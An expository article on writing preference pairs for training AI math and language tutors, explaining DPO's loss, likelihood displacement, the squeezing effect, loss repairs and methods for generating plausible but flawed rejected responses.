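# Preference pairs for training AI tutors: how to write rejected responses that are plausible yet flawed

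## Preference triples and the behaviour of a good tutor

AI tutors are language models that help a person learn, usually through a written conversation about a problem. A common way to build one is to train a general-purpose model further on examples of tutoring. One kind of example is the preference triple, also called a preference pair, which consists of a tutoring situation, a preferred response and a rejected response. Training should make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

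Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, built triples of this kind for school mathematics. In one of them, the tutor asks how much a fuel tank holds if it is 7/8 full and using 12 gallons leaves it half full. The pupil calls the capacity x and writes a correct equation, 7/8x − 12 = 1/2x. The pupil then sets out to add 12 to both sides and multiply by 8, but adds the 96 only to the right side and gets 7x − 96 = 4x + 96. This leads to 3x = 192 and an answer of 64 gallons, twice the true capacity.

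A tutor could praise the setup, then ask what the equation looks like after adding 12 to both sides, and which side gets the +96 after multiplying by 8. Or the tutor could write out the working (7x = 4x + 96, so 3x = 96, so x = 32) and say that the tank holds 32 gallons. Both responses are mathematically correct, and a pupil in a hurry would probably prefer the full working, but it leaves the pupil nothing to do. In this triple, the prompt is the conversation up to that point, the chosen response is the one with the targeted questions, and the rejected response is the full solution.

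### Why an ordinary assistant gives the full solution

Solving a problem and teaching someone to solve it are different goals. A model trained for correctness will usually give the whole answer, as Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*

*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong this habit was in one university course on AI. The researchers sorted 14,637 replies to 203 students by how much help each gave. The replies came from GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model whose only standing instruction was "You are a helpful assistant." Complete solutions made up 55.2% of the replies, explanations that the student still had to apply made up 40.3%, and hints made up 0.3% (43 replies). The true share of complete solutions is probably higher, because the automatic classifier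 mistook solutions for explanations more often than the reverse. The figures cover one course and one model, and many students were asking for code, but the average amount of help was also high for conceptual questions.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, still often gave the pupil the full solution and the final answer in the responses that Petukhova and colleagues read. Instructions make a difference for some models. In *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024) prompted seven models to act as expert tutors. GPT-4 revealed the answer in about 47% of its responses, while Anthropic's Sonnet did so in about 5%.

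Learners may well prefer a tutor that gives them the full solution. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) cites a classroom assistant that never showed solution code, whose students consistently wanted it to be more direct than was good for them. If learners do have this preference, a developer who asked them to pick the better of two responses could end up with triples that favour the full solution.

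Less help is not better in general. Education researchers describe an assistance dilemma, in which too little help stalls learners and too much spares them the effort that produces learning. Lee and colleagues could not determine where the balance lies. The average level of help that students received explained only 1 to 2 percentage points more of the variation in their exam scores, and none of those gains was statistically significant. But nearly all the replies were at the two highest levels of help, so the data could hardly have shown a difference.

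### What a triple adds to a demonstration

The simplest way to train a tutor is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect good tutoring responses and train the model to imitate them, given the preceding conversation. In the fuel tank example, SFT would make the targeted question more likely and other responses less likely overall, but nothing in the data singles out the full solution as a response to avoid. A model that already tended to give full solutions can therefore keep some of that tendency.

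A triple contains two responses to the same pupil, problem and mistake, so the difference between them shows that finishing the algebra for this pupil is worse than asking about the step where it went wrong. Adak and colleagues similarly think that SFT teaches the form of tutoring but not how to weigh competing goals, and that preference training suits cases where several responses are plausible but differ in how well they teach.

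Most of the tutoring work that follows uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Earlier methods trained a separate reward model to score responses, then trained the language model to score well. DPO trains the language model directly on the triples, using a frozen copy from before preference training as a reference model. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) says this is usually the model straight after SFT. For each triple, DPO measures how much more or less likely each response is under the current model than under the reference model. It then adjusts the current model to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

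The evidence is mixed on how much preference training adds to SFT. Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that DPO clearly outperformed SFT on their own measures. In a small human evaluation by Petukhova and colleagues, annotators preferred the SFT version of an 8-billion-parameter model to the untrained version in 67.6% of comparisons, but preferred the DPO version to the SFT version in only 35.3%. Annotators could also call two responses equally good or equally poor, so SFT did not necessarily win the rest. Still, the results suggest that a large part of the improvement came from demonstrations.

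Sonkar and colleagues define the prompt in a tutoring triple as the whole conversation between pupil and tutor up to the point where the tutor must respond. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026) likewise conditions each response on the question and every earlier turn. Developers can also add information that a human tutor would have. When Petukhova and colleagues gave their 8-billion-parameter DPO model the correct solution and a flag for whether the pupil was right, GPT-5 judged 60.1% of its responses factually sound, compared with 48.4% when the model had only the dialogue.

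### Synthetic pairs and judge models

Petukhova and colleagues used synthetic data for mathematics. They considered it too expensive to have human tutors write both responses, since an expert would have to inspect each solution, find the mistake, write good feedback, and then write controlled worse versions of it. Instead, GPT-5 wrote the chosen responses and GPT-4.1 edited each one into versions that fail on a named criterion, which produced 29,390 pairs.

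*AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), on tutoring in low-resource languages, takes its chosen responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and its rejected ones, which are supposed to be wrong, from small Llama-3 and Gemma-2 models. In *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, a real tutor wrote the chosen response, and an SFT model that imitates the average tutor generated the rejected one. The rejected response may be decent, but it is more generic than what that tutor would have written.

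(The word "teacher" can also mean a large model that produces training data for a small one, as in Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Aligning Teacher with Student Preferences for Tailored Training Data Generation*, but here it always means a tutor of human learners.)

People cannot read every pair when there are tens of thousands, so developers often use a judge model, a language model that scores a response or picks the better of two. Adak and colleagues warn that a judge is part of the training method, not a neutral instrument. Results from tutoring also give reason for care. In 2024 Maurya and colleagues compared judge models with human annotators and found mostly negative correlations on the pedagogical dimensions, though they tried only one prompt and two fairly small models.

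Later judges do better but still disagree with each other. Petukhova and colleagues used both GPT-5 and LoMTL, a small model built for rating tutors. GPT-5 found a clear next step in 76% of its own factually correct responses, while LoMTL found one in 20% of the same responses. On the pairs that humans had also compared, GPT-5 agreed with the human choices at 0.44 and LoMTL at 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among the human annotators was only 0.55 on a related measure. Part of the problem is therefore the task itself, since people do not fully agree on which tutoring response is better.

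### What counts as a good tutoring response

Sonkar and colleagues coined the term pedagogical alignment for training a language model to follow effective teaching strategies, which in practice means guiding a learner with hints, questions and targeted feedback instead of answering outright. To label one response as better than another, developers have to break that aim into behaviours a rater can check.

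Maurya and colleagues compared four earlier rubrics and merged them into eight dimensions for judging how a tutor responds to a pupil's mistake in mathematics. Petukhova and colleagues used five criteria to write their preference pairs, and *GRADE* (2026), a method for evaluating AI tutors, uses four. Six behaviours recur in this literature, though not every rubric covers all of them.

| Behaviour | Maurya and colleagues | Petukhova and colleagues | *GRADE* |
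|---|---|---|---|
| Stating correct facts | Part of "providing guidance" | Factuality | No separate dimension |
| Noticing the mistake | Mistake identification | Mistake identification | Mistake identification |
| Addressing the actual misconception | Mistake location | Targetedness | Mistake location |
| Withholding the final answer | Revealing of the answer | Revealing answer | No separate dimension |
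| Giving a next step | Actionability | No separate criterion | Actionability |
| Encouraging the pupil | Tutor tone | No separate criterion | No separate dimension |

In the fuel tank example, a response can fail on one behaviour at a time. A tutor who confirms that 64 is correct has the facts wrong. One who only calls the approach clever is encouraging but has not noticed the mistake. A reminder to combine like terms carefully is true and sounds like teaching, but it does not point out the misplaced 96. The full solution finds and corrects the mistake, and fails only because it solves the problem for the pupil. On the next step, Maurya and colleagues ask that a response not be vague or end the conversation.

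A tutor can do well on one of these behaviours and badly on another. In the same study, novice human tutors withheld the answer in 80% of their responses, yet fewer than 2% of those responses made clear what the pupil should do next. Many were short remarks such as "good try". GPT-4 noticed the mistake in 94% of cases but gave the answer away in nearly half. It still scored high for guidance, partly because the responses that revealed the answer also explained it. A full solution can therefore score quite well on a rubric that doesn't measure whether the tutor withholds the answer.

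In these rubrics, "good" mostly means that a rater, working from principles of learning science, judged the response to be good. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of tutoring systems and found that 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, while ten measured whether people learned. One of those ten tested transfer to new material or delayed retention.

Several of the behaviours depend on the situation, especially withholding the answer. Maurya and colleagues justify withholding on the grounds that most dialogues in their data are short and the pupil goes wrong early in the solution. Petukhova and colleagues accept that a tutor must sometimes give the answer to a substep. Sonkar and colleagues generated their conversations with a prompt that has the tutor start with feedback and hints, then give the solution if the student still cannot answer after multiple attempts. Suppose the pupil with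 the fuel tank has now tried the same step four times, has answered the tutor's question about the +96, and still gets 64. Working through that step, or even the whole solution, may now be the better response, so the rejected response from the original triple could be the chosen one here.

Whether a tutor should point out a mistake also depends on the situation, because the pupil may not have made one. A model trained only on examples where pupils make mistakes may start correcting pupils who are right, so Petukhova and colleagues added 3,769 examples with correct solutions to their SFT data.

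A developer writing triples for a tutor has to decide how flawed the rejected response should be, from a plain falsehood to a decent reply that is slightly too generic. The developer also has to understand what goes wrong when language models write the pairs, causing the tutor to learn from differences that no teacher chose.

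## What training does with a rejected response

How flawed a rejected response should be depends partly on how DPO uses it. DPO's loss function, which training minimizes, determines how strongly each triple changes the model. A rejected response can also change the likelihood of replies that are not in the data.

### The DPO loss

A language model produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities. That product is usually tiny, so the calculations use natural logarithms.

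Take a prompt x with a chosen response c and a rejected response r. Let π be the model in training and π_ref the frozen reference model. The log-ratio of the chosen response is log π(c | x) − log π_ref(c | x). It starts at 0 and rises or falls as training makes the response more or less likely. The rejected response has a log-ratio of the same form. The margin m is the difference between them, multiplied by a constant β:

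m = β × (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected)

loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The function σ converts any margin into a number between 0 and 1. A large positive margin gives a loss close to 0, and training minimises the average loss over all triples.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives this loss from the older method, which uses a separate reward model. That method maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best model multiplies each reference probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives β times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of human choice, gives the probability that a rater picks c over r as σ(reward of c − reward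 of r). The prompt term cancels in the subtraction, which leaves σ(m).

The margin measures how far the model has moved from the reference, so it can be positive while the rejected response is still more likely than the preferred one. Suppose the reference model gives the full solution to the fuel tank problem a log-probability of −40 and the targeted question −70. If training raises the question's log-ratio to 20 above the full solution's, the margin is positive and the loss is low, but the full solution is still e^10, or about 22,000, times more likely than the question. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that DPO can fail to correct how a model ranks two responses.

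### How much each pair counts

Training changes the model by following the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that reduces the loss fastest. For one triple, the update is proportional to

β × σ(−m) × (∇ log π(c | x) − ∇ log π(r | x))

The symbol ∇ is the change in the model's parameters that most steeply raises the quantity after it. The update therefore pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The pair's weight in the update is σ(−m). The figures below use β = 0.1, as Sonkar and colleagues did for their tutors.

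| Gap between the log-ratios | Margin m | Loss | Pair weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 60 | 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, whether the rejected response is a decent hint or a remark about football, because the model and its reference are identical at that point. An obviously bad response therefore affects training at first, but has little effect once the model has separated it from the chosen one. At a gap of 60, the pair has 1/200 of its original weight, while a pair that is harder to separate still has much of its own.

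The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version of the method without it could make the language model degenerate.

The size of the update depends on the rejected response's gradient as well as the weight. For a single token, the downward push on the model's raw score is proportional to 1 minus the token's current probability, so the factor is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01 and 0.1 for one with a probability of 0.9. A far-fetched response therefore affects the model at nearly full strength early in training, even though the model would almost never have produced it.

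*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, reports that the falling weight is often too weak to suppress the gradient from an easy rejected response. The gradient can stay large and noisy even after the loss has become small.

### How the chosen response can become less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose training moves the chosen response to a log-ratio of −5 and the rejected one to −15. The gap is 10, the margin is 1, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.31, even though the chosen response is now e^5 (about 148) times less likely than it was at the start.

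The effect in use may be less dramatic than that figure sounds. Over a reply of 100 tokens, it means each token is about 5% less likely on average. Probabilities sum to 1, so some other responses must have become more likely, but the triple does not determine which.

Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement, and describe it as benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if they are much worse. In the fuel tank example, it would be benign if the probability moved to a differently worded question about the misplaced 96, and catastrophic if it moved to a reworded version of the full solution.

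*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows why the loss allows this. In its example, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. If training doubles the chosen response's probability to 0.8 and leaves the rejected one's at 0.1, the log-ratio gap is 0.69. If training instead halves the chosen response's probability to 0.2 and cuts the rejected one's to 0.001, the gap is 3.9. DPO assigns the lower loss to the second result, although most developers would want the first. Lowering the rejected response's probability towards zero is enough to minimise the loss, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen one's.

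Researchers have seen the effect many times in real training. *MaPPO* (2025) cites two 2024 studies, by Pal and colleagues and by Tajwar and colleagues, that found through analysis and experiment that DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen response. *3D-Properties* describes a drastic drop in the probability of the rejected response, after which learning degrades into suppressing responses. Its experiments include mathematical problem-solving and a small artificial model.

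### Pairs that are too similar

Razin and colleagues looked for the simplest setting in which displacement occurs. They trained a model on one prompt with single-token responses. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. When "No" was the chosen response and "Never" the rejected one, the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B, a small open model, fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01. "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability increased most.

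In their explanation, a token's score depends on how well its vector (a list of numbers) lines up with the model's internal state. Training on this pair moves the state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction can remove much of what the two have in common, including their negative meaning. The resulting direction may have little to do with "No", and other tokens that lie in that direction gain probability.

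The same thing can happen with full responses. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. They sampled two responses to each request from the model. If one refused and the other answered, they marked the refusal as better. In over 70% of cases both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The models were trained to prefer one refusal over another, and much of the probability moved from refusals to compliant responses.

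A tutor could plausibly fail in the same way. Suppose a developer samples two replies from a model that already asks good questions, then marks the slightly better question as chosen. If training makes both questions less likely, it may make a reply that gives the full solution more likely. Razin and colleagues tested refusals and general assistant data, not teaching, so the tutoring example is an inference from the mechanism.

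To measure similarity, they used the model's internal vectors instead of the words. Their CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity) adds up the vectors for all positions in each response, giving one total for the chosen response, H_c, and one for the rejected response, H_r. The score is

CHES = (H_c · H_r) − (H_c · H_c)

where the dot is an inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more the chosen responses lost, and in the groups with the lowest scores the chosen responses became more likely.

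Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who make degraded responses by editing good ones, since a small change in wording does not necessarily have a small effect on the model, though a large change does not guarantee that displacement will be avoided. In pairs with high CHES scores, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one, because more positions add more to the score's first term. A tutoring triple that rejects a long solution in favour of a short question has the same difference in length. The researchers therefore corrected the score for length before using it to filter data.

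Filtering worked well for the refusals. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest corrected scores, DPO raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that the rate dropped again. A developer with expensive tutoring data may not want to discard 85% or more of it. The researchers also point out that displacement may be harmless in many general tasks, since DPO often improves models there.

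### Rejected responses that were already unlikely

A rejected response can also cause trouble if the model is very unlikely to produce it. When training pushes down a response that is already unlikely, it has little probability to remove from that response, and instead moves probability from most other responses to whichever one was already the most likely. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this the squeezing effect.

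Suppose a tutor has four possible replies to the pupil with the fuel tank, and training takes one step of size 1 to make one of them less likely. That reply's raw score falls by 1 minus its probability, and the raw score of every other reply rises by that reply's own probability, so the most likely of them gains the most.

| Reply | Before | After pushing down the off-topic remark | After pushing down the full solution |
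|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Targeted question | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Vague encouragement | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Off-topic remark | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Lowering the probability of the off-topic remark also makes the full solution more likely and the targeted question less likely. Lowering the probability of the full solution frees a lot of probability, some of which goes to the targeted question.

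This calculation covers only the downward push. DPO also pushes the chosen response up, and with four independent replies that would more than offset the loss. In real text, the two pushes do not cancel as simply, because after the first word where the responses differ, the model predicts each later token from different preceding text. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in practice than in their analysis.

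Their experiments show the predicted pattern. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, all with fewer than 3 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples from each of two general assistant datasets. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected responses and reworded versions of both all became less likely. To find out where the probability had gone, the researchers recorded the model's most likely token at each position in every chosen response. The average log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses more slowly, from −130 to −90.

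The squeezing effect therefore affects a tutor differently depending on its most likely reply when DPO begins. Sonkar and colleagues found that untrained models assigned more probability to direct solutions than to hints, and that SFT only partly corrected this. If the full solution is still the most likely reply after SFT, far-fetched rejected responses could strengthen the tendency the developer wants to remove. The effect could do less harm if SFT has already made a targeted question the most likely reply.

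Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. This raises the probability of the rejected responses, so that DPO has room to lower it. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than a model given ordinary SFT, winning about 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3. For a tutor, this method means first training the model to give full solutions or false feedback, then relying on DPO to undo that training. A developer could instead sample the rejected responses from the tutor itself, so that they are already fairly likely.

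### Different from the chosen response, but likely for the model

Razin and colleagues recommend pairs whose responses are clearly distinct, while Ren and Sutherland's analysis supports using rejected responses that are not too far-fetched. This advice is compatible because the first concerns how far apart the two responses are in the model's representation, and the second concerns how far the rejected response is from what the model would normally produce.

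The full solution to the fuel tank problem works well as a rejected response because it is quite different from the targeted question and an ordinary model is very likely to produce it. A remark about football is also different, but a model is too unlikely to produce it. A second question about the misplaced 96, slightly less clear than the first, is likely enough but may be too similar.

A pair can also have both problems. If a large model writes a good response and then edits it, the two versions may be close in content, while a small tutor model finds both unlikely because it writes in a different style. Ren and Sutherland noticed that their models treated all ChatGPT responses as very similar, even when their meanings differed. They saw this in how training on one response changed the likelihood of another, which is a different measure from CHES. Still, it suggests that the model being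 trained may treat two responses from the same source as more similar than a teacher would.

Displacement also depends on the other pairs in the data. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) connects it to correlations in meaning among the pairs that a model processes together. Tutoring data may well have such correlations, since thousands of triples can involve similar algebra mistakes and hints. Razin and colleagues show that displacement also gets worse when the chosen response to one prompt is the rejected response to another. Such reuse can be legitimate in tutoring, as when a pupil has failed several times and now needs the full solution.

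Researchers do not always separate the two problems. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* uses "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as names for the same fall in the chosen response's likelihood, and traces it to the downward push on the rejected response. Treating them as one problem makes sense when designing a new loss, but the distinction is useful when writing triples, because replacing a far-fetched rejected response with a near-copy of the chosen one would trade one problem for the other.

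### Repairs to the loss

The most direct fix is to add an SFT term to the DPO loss, so the model also learns to imitate the chosen response. The new loss is the DPO loss plus α × (−log π(c | x)), where α sets the SFT term's strength. This term pushes up the probability of the chosen response even after the pair weight has shrunk.

The added SFT term is difficult to balance against DPO. At β = 0.1, DPO starts by pushing the chosen response up with a strength of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, while the SFT term pushes with a strength of α. With the common setting α = 1, the SFT term is 20 times stronger at the start, and its share grows as the pair weight falls, so the model is mostly doing SFT. In the illustration by Cho and colleagues, the original problem remained at values of α up to 0.1, α = 1 worked well, and α = 10 took the model far from its reference. In the refusal experiments, an SFT term prevented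 the drop in refusals, but filtering the pairs raised the refusal rate more.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. As Cho and colleagues write it, the method subtracts λ × max(0, −β × log-ratio of chosen) from the margin, where λ sets the size of the penalty. In the earlier example, with log-ratios of −5 for the chosen response and −15 for the rejected one, the ordinary margin is 1. With λ = 5, the penalty is 2.5, so the adjusted margin is −1.5 and the loss is 1.70, well above the starting value of 0.69. Training therefore pushes strongly to make the chosen response more likely.

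But training can still lower the loss by making the rejected response less likely. If the chosen response stays at −5 and the rejected one falls to −45, the adjusted margin is 1.5 and the loss is 0.20. For this reason, Cho and colleagues argue that DPO-Positive does not remove the underlying flaw. With a larger λ, the rejected response would have to fall further to reach the same loss, but the penalty does not limit how much that fall can add to the margin.

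Their own method, Bounded-DPO, does set a limit. Where the DPO loss contains the current probability of the rejected response, they substitute a mixture:

λ × π(r | x) + (1 − λ) × π_ref(r | x)

Here λ lies between 0 and 1 and is not the penalty constant from DPO-Positive. The reference model is frozen, so the mixture cannot fall below (1 − λ) × π_ref(r | x). With λ = 0.5, reducing the rejected response's probability to zero only halves the mixture, which adds at most 0.69 to the log-ratio gap. Any further increase in the gap has to come from the chosen response.

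The change reverses the ranking in the earlier comparison. When the chosen response rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the gap is still 0.69. When it falls to 0.2 and the rejected response falls to 0.001, the gap is now about −0.01, slightly worse than no training at all. Cho and colleagues also prove that the chosen response keeps at least (1 − λ) of its reference probability, which is half in this example. The proof considers a single pair and assumes that every step reduces the loss, which ordinary training on many pairs does not ensure. They also report that the method outperformed the existing alternatives in their experiments with real models.

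*MaPPO* similarly softens the downward push, using prior knowledge about the responses. Ordinary DPO lowers the probability of every token in a rejected response, even those unrelated to the rejection. This matters for tutoring because the full solution to the fuel tank problem is almost entirely correct algebra. The line 7x = 4x + 96 is true, and a good tutor may need to write it in a later turn. *GAW-PO* (2026) gives each rejected token a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 is the ordinary DPO penalty, and uses lower weights for tokens whose penalty seems to interfere with the preferred behaviour.

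### Several rejected responses to one prompt

A developer often has more than one rejected response for the same situation, as Petukhova and colleagues did. The simplest approach is to make a separate triple from each one. Training then weights each triple separately, so an easy rejected response loses influence while a difficult one keeps it.

Some methods put all the rejected responses into one loss instead. *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a version that averages their log-ratios and subtracts the average from the log-ratio of the chosen response. The models recommend music, books and games. The chosen response is the item a user picked next, and the rejected ones are items the user did not pick. Adding rejected items helped at first, but past a certain number the recommendations worsened sharply while the loss kept falling.

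The averaging explains much of this. Suppose nine of ten rejected responses have a gap of 60 and one has a gap of 0. The average gap is 54, so at β = 0.1 the margin is 5.4 and the shared weight is about 0.0045. The one response that the model has not yet learned to avoid gets a tenth of that, about 0.00045. In a triple of its own, it would have a weight of 0.5, roughly 1,000 times as much.

Hu and colleagues found signs of this crowding out. Successful training should have reduced the share of rejected items that the model rated at least as likely as the chosen one, but that share rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. The researchers attribute this to the SFT stage, which had already taught the model to tell most items apart, so the large majority were easy.

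Their remedy, DynamicPO, chooses among the rejected items during training. If any of them are more likely under the model than the chosen item, DynamicPO trains on those. Otherwise it sorts the rejected items into three clusters by likelihood and uses only the most likely cluster. It also gives each selected item its own β, with a lower value for items that are hard to tell from the chosen one, so that the model can move further from its reference on those. Hu and colleagues report better recommendations on all three datasets with almost no extra computation.

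A tutoring response is much longer than a song title, and its faults are more varied, so the results may not carry over directly. The selection rule also relies on correct labels. If a tutor model assigns a higher probability to the rejected reply than to the chosen one, the rejected reply may be a mistake the model is prone to make and needs to unlearn, or it may be a good reply with the wrong label. DynamicPO would train heavily on it in either case.

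## Ways to generate the two responses by prompting

When language models write both responses, the developer needs to know which is better. The developer can build the pair so that one response should be worse, and mark it as rejected without comparing the two. Alternatively, the developer can collect several responses, have a judge model or a person assess them, and pair good ones with bad ones.

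Labeling each response according to the prompt that produced it removes the need to judge the pair afterwards. But if the response meant to be flawed lacks the intended fault, the label is wrong, and no later step checks for this.

### A strong model and a weak one

A developer can send the same prompt to a stronger and a weaker model and mark the stronger model's reply as chosen. The label then depends on the models' general ability rather than on the two replies.

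Sonkar and colleagues took this approach for biology tutoring in 2024. They started from CLASS, an earlier framework in which GPT-4 writes mock conversations between a student and a tutor about textbook problems. Before each message, the tutor fills in several fields, including its assessment of the student's answer (for example, incorrect, partly correct or off topic), the action it will take (such as offering a hint or giving the solution), and whether the current subproblem is still in progress. CLASS included these fields so that teachers could follow the tutor's reasoning, but Sonkar and colleagues used them to find disagreements between tutors.

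The dataset had 1,738 conversations of about eight rounds each, of which 600 were used for SFT, 600 for preference training and 450 for testing. An open model was fine-tuned on GPT-4's replies, and then this SFT tutor and GPT-4 each responded to the same conversations. If the two responses differed in any of the three fields, GPT-4's became the chosen response and the SFT tutor's the rejected one. In one such pair, GPT-4 encourages the student to try again, while the SFT tutor gives the correct answer.

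The rule treats GPT-4 as right whenever the two tutors disagree, so the label is wrong if GPT-4 misread the student's answer and the SFT tutor did not. The rule also doesn't measure how well the messages teach, so two replies with identical fields never form a pair, even if one hint is much clearer than the other.

The reported accuracy is the share of labels that match GPT-4's, averaged over the three fields. F1 is a score that balances missed labels against false ones.

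| Model | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after DPO | F1 after SFT | F1 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 65% | 74% | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Zephyr-7B | 23% | 73% | 0.26 | 0.55 |

Preference training also helped in longer conversations. The Llama SFT model's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% by the eighth round, while the preference-trained versions stayed around 75%. The gain may not require paired responses. KTO, which treats each response separately as a good or bad example, reached 75% for Llama, 72% for Mistral and 75% for Zephyr.

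These figures measure agreement with GPT-4, not good teaching. The test conversations came from the same generator as the training data, and the replies used in DPO included the fields, so the models were trained on exactly what the test measured. The DPO models were also trained on 600 more conversations than the SFT models, which could account for some of the gain. Zephyr's very large improvement is probably due in large part to the poor performance of its SFT version.

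*AFRILANGTUTOR* applies the same idea to ten African languages, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the strong model. It starts from dictionary entries that native speakers had checked, so that the lessons use real words and meanings. It also varies the learner's side of the triple, so that some learners misspell the word they are asking about, some are too vague, and some base a question on a false meaning. The dataset has about 31,000 pairs.

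The researchers then compared three sources of rejected responses for a Llama-3-8B tutor. They scored the tutor's replies with ChrF++, which measures overlap with a reference answer. SFT alone scored 28.5. Adding DPO lowered the score to 25.5 with rejected responses from Llama-3-8B itself, hardly changed it (28.3) with those from Llama-3.1-8B, and raised it to 30.0 with those from Gemma-2-2B. The researchers think that another model's mistakes give a clearer contrast.

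Gemma's weakness probably doesn't explain the result. When GPT-5.2 rated the untrained models as language tutors, Gemma-2-2B scored 57.1% and Llama-3-8B 58.5%, and they were nearly equal in linguistic and cultural accuracy. The result complicates the advice to sample rejected responses from the tutor itself. But overlap with a reference answer is a poor measure of teaching, and the rejected responses appear to come from Llama-3-8B before SFT made it the tutor.

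*PopAlign* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) checked how often the stronger model's response is actually better, using general assistant prompts rather than tutoring ones. Yi-34B-Chat wrote the chosen responses, and the rejected ones came from either the smaller Yi-6B-Chat or Vicuna-33B, a model of similar size that ranked lower on public leaderboards. In a sample of 200, GPT-4 preferred the chosen response in 88% of the pairs with Yi-6B and 84% of those with Vicuna. PairRM, a model built for ranking responses, preferred it in only 73% and 65.5%, respectively. So even when one model is clearly stronger, a fair number of the labels are doubtful.

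When a weak model writes the rejected response and another model writes the preferred one, the responses differ in ways unrelated to teaching, such as length, layout and recurring phrases, and a tutor can learn to tell them apart by those differences. The developer also has little control over which mistakes the weak model makes.

### One model under opposed instructions

Using one model for both responses removes some of these differences. Yang, Klein and colleagues introduced such a method in *RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, 2023). The model answers the same query twice, once with a prompt that encourages a desirable quality and once with a prompt that encourages its opposite. The reply to the positive prompt becomes the chosen response, without a judge.

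Wang and colleagues tested a version in which the prompt is only a short prefix at the start of the model's reply, either "(helpful, harmless)" or "(unhelpful, harmful)". The developer removes the prefix before training. They also tried two longer prompts. One shows the model a few examples of good or bad answers. One of the bad examples answers a question about stress by saying it's all in your head. The other prompt asks the model to think about what makes a response good or bad before writing one, and the developer keeps only the response.

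| Prompt | Pairs where GPT-4 preferred the chosen response | Pairs where PairRM did |
|---|---|---|
| Short prefix | 75.5% | 56.5% |
| Good or bad examples | 76.5% | 65.5% |
| Thinking before writing | 91.5% | 85.5% |

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a fixed prefix or set of examples pushes every pair towards the same contrast, whether or not it suits the question. A model that reasons first can work out what a bad answer to each question would look like.

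In one of their pairs, the prefix had little effect. The query is about the currency of the Comoros. The chosen response gives only the name, the Comorian franc. The rejected response, which the model wrote under the negative prefix, gives the same name, then adds several sentences about the currency's symbol, subdivision and exchange rate. Both answer the question, and the most obvious difference is length. Training on many such pairs may unintentionally teach a model to be brief.

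Wang and colleagues trained Yi-6B-Chat on pairs from six methods, including all three of these prompts. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, the model's win rate rose from 11.8% to 19.0%, compared with 16.9% when they trained it on RLCD pairs alone. They attribute the gain to the variety of contrasts, but using six methods also produced six pairs for each query, so the extra data may account for part of it. Among the individual methods, thinking before writing gave the most consistent improvement.

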